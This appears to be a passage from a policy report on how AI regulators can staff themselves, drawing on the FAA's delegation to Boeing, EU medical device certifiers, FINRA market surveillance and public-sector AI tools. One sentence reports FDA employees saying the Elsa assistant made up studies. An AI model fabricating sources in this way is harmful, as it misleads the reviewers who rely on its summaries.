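The 40 or so jobs planned for 2027 would be just enough for the simple 10% case if all of them went to the safety unit and the Commission offered the same number in each of the next three years. But many will go to the compliance unit, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. Losses of 20% are also plausible, because AI specialists on short contracts have more reason to leave than FAA inspectors do, and better-paid jobs to go to. FAA inspectors generally join in mid-career, in permanent posts, and the average retirement age for the agency's safety-critical staff is 66.

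### Who has left, and why

AISI has been better at attracting senior people than at keeping them. Its careers page now lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, who was research director, as former staff. A former official from the intelligence agency GCHQ also replaced its director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two other directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

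Non-profits, as well as AI companies, compete for these specialists. In 2026, researchers left AISI's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend, to form a non-profit called Resolution with staff from another research group (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, so it could grow to twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Its $160 million grant (*Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*) is larger than AISI's start-up budget. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

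In his farewell message, Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI and said that bureaucratic friction there had generally eased. A friendly farewell is weak evidence about what staff dislike, but he gave no sign that another £20,000 would have kept him. He planned to continue advising the institute, so it would not lose all his expertise.

Public bodies also lose specialists to each other. Transformer found that at least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the AI Office.

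These cases don't show how often people leave. AISI may have kept most of its staff, including some who could earn far more elsewhere. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If AISI and the AI Office published how many people join and leave each year, as the FAA does, outsiders could calculate a loss rate instead of guessing between 10% and 20%.

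### Which remedies would help?

Special pay scales are affordable for a small team. Paying each of 40 specialists an extra €40,000 a year would cost the AI Office €1.6 million, about 3% of its reported budget. If higher pay cut yearly staff losses from 20% to 10%, the office would need 39 fewer recruits over the four years of growth, but nobody knows whether higher pay would have that effect. AISI's allowance makes its offers more attractive, but senior staff have left anyway. To pay more, the AI Office would probably need a change to EU staff rules, which fix its pay scales.

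Direct hiring power lets a regulator appoint qualified people without the usual competition. The FAA received this power for inspectors in 2025. It also offered some recruits $25,000 for taking jobs in hard-to-staff places and agreeing to stay three years, and some $10,000 for moving more than 100 miles. Hiring rose by about a fifth that year, but the FAA still hired 104 fewer people than planned. The measures may have helped, although the FAA was trying several at once and would probably have hired more people without them.

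If 39 recruits each started six months sooner, the AI Office would gain almost 20 person-years of work. Faster hiring would not reduce the number who leave, so it should be combined with longer first contracts, which would cost little and may need no new law.

Secondments, in which another employer lends an employee for a limited time, can bring in a skill quickly. AISI uses them. They suit a defined task, such as designing a test for a new kind of cyberattack, but the knowledge leaves with the person unless a permanent colleague has worked alongside them. If the person needs three months to settle in, that takes up a quarter of a one-year secondment. Universities and other public agencies are safer lenders than AI companies, whose employees would return knowing how the regulator investigates.

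A regulator could avoid some of the competition by offering fellowships to younger researchers. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and Irving recommends AISI to those early in their careers. The regulator could train the fellows and offer the best ones permanent jobs. But fellows need supervision from experienced staff, so a team that has just lost its senior scientists would struggle to run fellowships.

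Training existing officials avoids most of the problems with nationality, vetting and recruitment. It works well for jobs that are mainly regulatory, such as checking incident reports or questioning a company about its procedures. The FAA's short courses are a misleading model for more technical jobs, because the agency requires its inspectors to have significant experience before they arrive, and its aviation safety staff are 46 on average when hired. A fifteen-week course may be enough to teach an experienced mechanic how to inspect for the government, but not to teach a competition lawyer how to test a frontier model.

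### Should regulators recruit from AI companies?

People who have built frontier models know which records a developer keeps, which tests are easy to pass and when an explanation sounds wrong. The Center for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argues for hiring them and notes that Britain's institute treated recruiting them as a measure of its own performance. In less than three months, the institute hired staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies. This shows that a government can attract such people, but not that they made its decisions better or more independent.

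These recruits may favour their former employer because they still own its shares, have friends there or hope to return. The posts in the AI Office's 2026 call are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, but strict rules can put candidates off. For instance, someone who has to sell shares before joining gives up possible gains as well as a higher salary.

A sensible compromise is to hire specialists from industry, require them to sell their shares and keep them off cases about their former employer for a few years. This causes few problems if recruits come from many companies. But if three of a regulator's five cybersecurity specialists used to work for the same developer, only two can examine it. The regulator therefore needs to track where its specialists come from as well as how many it has.

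Former company staff are most valuable, and probably least dangerous, when they design tests that apply to every developer. Colleagues can check that work, and an overly lenient test helps competitors as much as the former employer. Decisions about fines or withdrawing a model involve more discretion, so someone with no ties to the company should make them.

Such rules address recruits' past employment, but the AI Office's contracts also create a problem when specialists leave. Because of the six-year limit, even those who want to stay have to look for another job, and the best-paid jobs are likely to be at the companies they have been supervising.

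## How far can outside reviewers and software stand in for staff?

A regulator that cannot fill its posts can delegate some checks to approved outsiders or to employees of the companies it regulates, and can use software for some of the reading and comparing. Both can reduce the number of officials it needs, but someone on its staff still has to know whether the results are right.

### Who may act for the FAA

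American law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people and companies, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. At the end of 2024, 8,015 individuals held this authority, compared with about 7,700 people on the agency's own safety staff, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Workforce Plan*. Some are doctors who examine pilots, and others are engineers who check designs. Another 73 organisations, including Boeing, held a broader authority called an Organization Designation Authorization.

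A company with this authorisation sets up a separate unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. When the company designs a new aircraft, the unit compares the design with the regulations and sends the FAA its evidence. The law firm Adams and Reese explains that FAA staff have to review that evidence and that only the agency can issue the type certificate, which approves the design. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors also oversees each unit. Before approving a unit, the FAA considers whether the agency has enough staff to manage the arrangement.

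Delegation saves staff because the company's engineers already know the aircraft, so the FAA doesn't have to employ a specialist in every component. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft (DOT OIG, 2015). In 2019, 45 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 members of the Boeing unit that does delegated work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If those members spent a tenth of their time on delegated work, the FAA would need about 150 more people to do that work itself. But Boeing pays and supervises the unit's members, so they may have to choose between their employer's interests and the FAA's.

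### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight control software called MCAS, which was new to the 737, contributed to both crashes.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Safety documents about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, were among the items the agency first kept and later handed over. An international review found that the FAA could not independently assess Boeing's work on MCAS.

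Staffing was part of the reason. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. In a 2021 audit, DOT OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though the FAA and Boeing had both followed the official process. After delegating the work, the FAA had few people who knew enough about MCAS to see that it should take the work back.

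Conflicts of interest made this worse. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some of them raised safety problems inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's procedures also limited when they could contact FAA staff directly.

Hiring more FAA engineers would not have solved everything. The House committee's Democratic staff found in its report that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The FAA could point to a good record under delegation, since American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record supports delegating familiar work, but it is much weaker evidence for delegating work on new technology, because most of those flights used older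 designs.

### After the door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the report by American accident investigators at the NTSB, attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to ensure that workers properly refitted bolts they had removed during production. The investigators concluded that the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning also contributed.

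This accident complicates the obvious remedy of taking delegated work back. An airworthiness certificate confirms, at the end of production, that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, so the agency itself was responsible for the final check on this aircraft. An official who signs at that stage is unlikely to find bolts missing behind a cabin wall.

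FAA inspectors had also visited often, but better planning would have made the same hours more useful. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) counted more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when FAA policy required 54. Final assembly of the 737 and 787, however, involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors chose what to audit, often picking areas they already knew. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. Their database recorded a process only if they found a violation in it, so managers couldn't tell which processes nobody had checked.

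After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in factories, did more audits and began reviewing a standard set of production measures. It also capped 737 MAX production, and raised the limit from 38 to 42 a month in October 2025 after reviewing the production lines (Fortune, 2025). By then, an expert panel had found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still feared retaliation, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* describes revised rules under which the FAA approves the employees who act for it at aircraft designers, assigns them advisers and explicitly lets them contact the agency.

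The FAA then tested delegation before restoring it. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) expected would free inspectors for work earlier in production. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because findings over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

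Other regulators could copy this comparison, since the company and the regulator checked the same products at the same time. However, Boeing's staff knew about the test, and the announcement includes no fault counts. The comparison also covered only the last stage of production, where both sides might miss the most serious faults.

### Private certifiers of medical devices

The EU relies on notified bodies, which are mainly private companies, to check most medical devices above the lowest risk class. A manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it to audit the factory and examine the technical documents. National authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies. Unlike the members of Boeing's unit, the auditors don't work for the manufacturer, but they may lose a customer if they are stricter than their competitors.

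This system did not stop a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, from filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system and visited its factory, but the company knew about the visits in advance and hid the silicone. The EU responded in 2017 with stricter rules that require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, in addition to yearly audits.

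The stricter rules created a shortage of qualified reviewers, because every notified body had to apply for approval again. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Incomplete applications caused some of the delay. In 2023 the EU moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. As a result, patients had to rely for longer on devices that nobody had assessed under the stricter rules. Delegation had spared the authorities thousands of reviews, but it had not created enough qualified reviewers.

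### Outside experts for AI models

The AI Office can appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to evaluate models, but these experts must be independent of every AI provider. Christoph warns that evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff.

If each of the panel's 60 members could spare 20 eight-hour days a year from their other jobs, the panel would provide 9,600 hours a year, or 6.4 FTEs at 1,500 hours each. That would cover 16 model reviews of 600 hours each, provided the members had the right skills and did nothing else for the panel.

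Regulators can buy more specialist time through contracts. In 2025 the AI Office put €9 million of technical work out to tender, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as software for testing AI agents. If a year of one specialist's work costs €300,000, the €9 million would pay for 30 person-years in total. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the money has to cover computing and equipment.

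Contractors help most when they employ people the AI Office could not hire, such as a professor who won't leave a university or, where the contract allows it, a researcher without EU citizenship. They help much less if they recruit from the same few specialists as the AI Office. An engineer who leaves the AI Office to do the same tests for a contractor adds nothing to Europe's capacity and will probably cost more.

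Independent evaluators are also hard to find in such a small field. Evaluators who test models for developers need the developers' permission to continue, and may hope for more work from them. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave mostly people who have never examined an unreleased frontier model. A regulator can treat these evaluators like staff recruited from industry, letting them design tests but keeping them out of decisions about their own clients.

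Developers already do most of the testing of their own models, so AI regulators depend on company employees much as the FAA does. But the AI Office doesn't appoint or approve those employees. Requiring a few named safety staff at each developer to report problems directly to the regulator would copy a useful part of the FAA's system without letting the company approve its own model.

### Software that watches a market

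Stock market surveillance is well suited to automation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision, searches billions of trading records a day for signs of manipulation.

Brokers and exchanges send a record of every order to a central database, in a standard format, by the following morning. Each record shows the order's time, price and quantity, and whether the trader changed or cancelled it. Software links records from different exchanges and searches them for suspicious patterns. One is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price, profits from a smaller trade in the opposite direction, and then cancels the large orders.

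When the software finds this pattern, it alerts an analyst. The analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as news that changed the trader's mind, and may ask the broker for messages and other records. Investigators need this evidence because spoofing depends on the trader's intent, which a list of orders rarely proves by itself.

An AI regulator could automate some monitoring in the same way if developers reported a few facts in a standard format, including each model's version, release date, training computation and incidents. Software could then flag a model that came out without a safety report, or a company whose containment failures had suddenly increased. Most of what supervisors need to know is harder to standardise because it is in test reports, internal discussions and explanations of why a company judged a risk acceptable.

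Technology can also hide a staff shortage. FAA policy requires inspectors to postpone an inspection they cannot do on site. At the office overseeing United Airlines, where a third of posts were vacant, managers told inspectors to do some inspections remotely instead, according to Fortune (2026). The inspector general examined 33 reports of remote inspections. In nearly half, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable", the aviation blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026) reported.

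Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that the FAA's risk models do not account for the extra uncertainty of remote inspections. An airline could therefore look safer because inspectors had seen less of it, and the FAA might then send fewer people to check it.

### How much time does AI save?

Public bodies have begun to measure how much AI helps their staff, although the best figures come from general administration. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) examines its use across the French public sector. With AI, the legal department of the economic and finance ministries halved the time it spent on document research. At Services publics +, a programme for improving public services, staff who used AI to search documents cut the average response time from 19 days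 to three.

Only the first of these results is easy to convert into staffing needs. A reply that arrives after three days instead of 19 may have taken nearly as many hours to write, because letters spend most of their time waiting. Cunéo and colleagues also found that savings appear only after a period of learning and adjustment, and that costs often exceed forecasts.

The FDA has used AI for work closer to an AI regulator's. In 2025 it gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and compare product labels. After an earlier trial, an FDA official said that AI had cut review tasks from three days to minutes. In July 2025, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies.

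These accounts don't show how much time Elsa saves after someone checks its answers, or how often it is wrong. To find out, the FDA could give two groups of reviewers the same files, let only one group use the tool, and have a third group look for mistakes in both sets of results. Time spent correcting the tool's errors should count as review time.

### When hours halve and volume doubles

As an invented example, suppose a regulator receives 1,000 company reports a year, and each takes six hours to read. An AI tool halves the reading time. But companies also use AI, which makes long reports easier to write, and they now submit 2,000 a year, so the reports still take 6,000 hours to read.

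| | Calculation | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 reports × 6 hours ÷ 1,500 | 4.0 |
| Double the volume, no tool | 2,000 × 6 ÷ 1,500 | 8.0 |
| Double the volume, with the tool | 2,000 × 3 ÷ 1,500 | 4.0 |
| Investigating alerts | 117 × 5 ÷ 1,500 | 0.4 |
| Rereading a sample by hand | 100 × 6 ÷ 1,500 | 0.4 |
| Total with the tool | | 4.8 |

The regulator needs a fifth more staff than before, even though the tool works as promised. The tool is still worth having, because without it the regulator would need eight people.

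The figure of 117 alerts depends on assumptions about accuracy. If 20 of the 2,000 reports contain a serious problem and the tool finds 90% of them, it flags 18. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980, that adds 99 false alarms. About 85% of the alerts are then false, and the tool misses two serious problems. Staff who see so many false alarms may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

Rereading a sample is a weak check for missed problems, because a random sample of 100 from the 1,883 unflagged reports has only about a 10% chance of including either of the two reports with problems the tool missed. The regulator would learn more by mixing old reports with known problems in with new ones and counting how many of the known problems the tool finds.

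Saving time on one task also has a limited effect on total staffing. In the earlier example of a regulator overseeing eight AI companies, halving the time for each model review would reduce the total from 98 FTEs to about 88.

### Which judgments should stay in-house?

A regulator should decide for itself what to delegate, and review that decision whenever the product changes. The FAA's experience with MCAS shows why this takes technical staff as well as managers, since someone has to recognise when a seemingly small change is new and dangerous. The same people should choose the tests an outside evaluator runs and decide beforehand what result would cause concern, because an evaluator who sets both the test and the pass mark is effectively setting policy.

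Officials also have to decide how many false alarms to accept from software in order to miss fewer real problems. The supplier can adjust the tool, but the choice depends on how much harm a missed problem could do. Officials should also be the ones to interpret the law, order changes to a model and impose fines, because they have to answer for those decisions in court.

A regulator can rely on outside reviewers only if it can repeat some of their work. If it contracted out 40 model reviews a year, it might spend 60 hours planning and checking each one and repeat four of them in full, at 600 hours each. That comes to 4,800 hours, or 3.2 FTEs, compared with 16 FTEs to do all 40 reviews itself. Those three or so people would need to be at least as skilled as the contractors, and losing one of them would remove almost a third of the regulator's ability to check.

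The regulator would be less fragile if it did some reviews itself. To do ten in-house and contract out the other 30, checking those in the same way, it would need 6.4 FTEs. That is twice as many as it would need if it contracted out everything, but its staff would regularly test models themselves and could take over a review if a contractor failed or turned out to have a conflict of interest.
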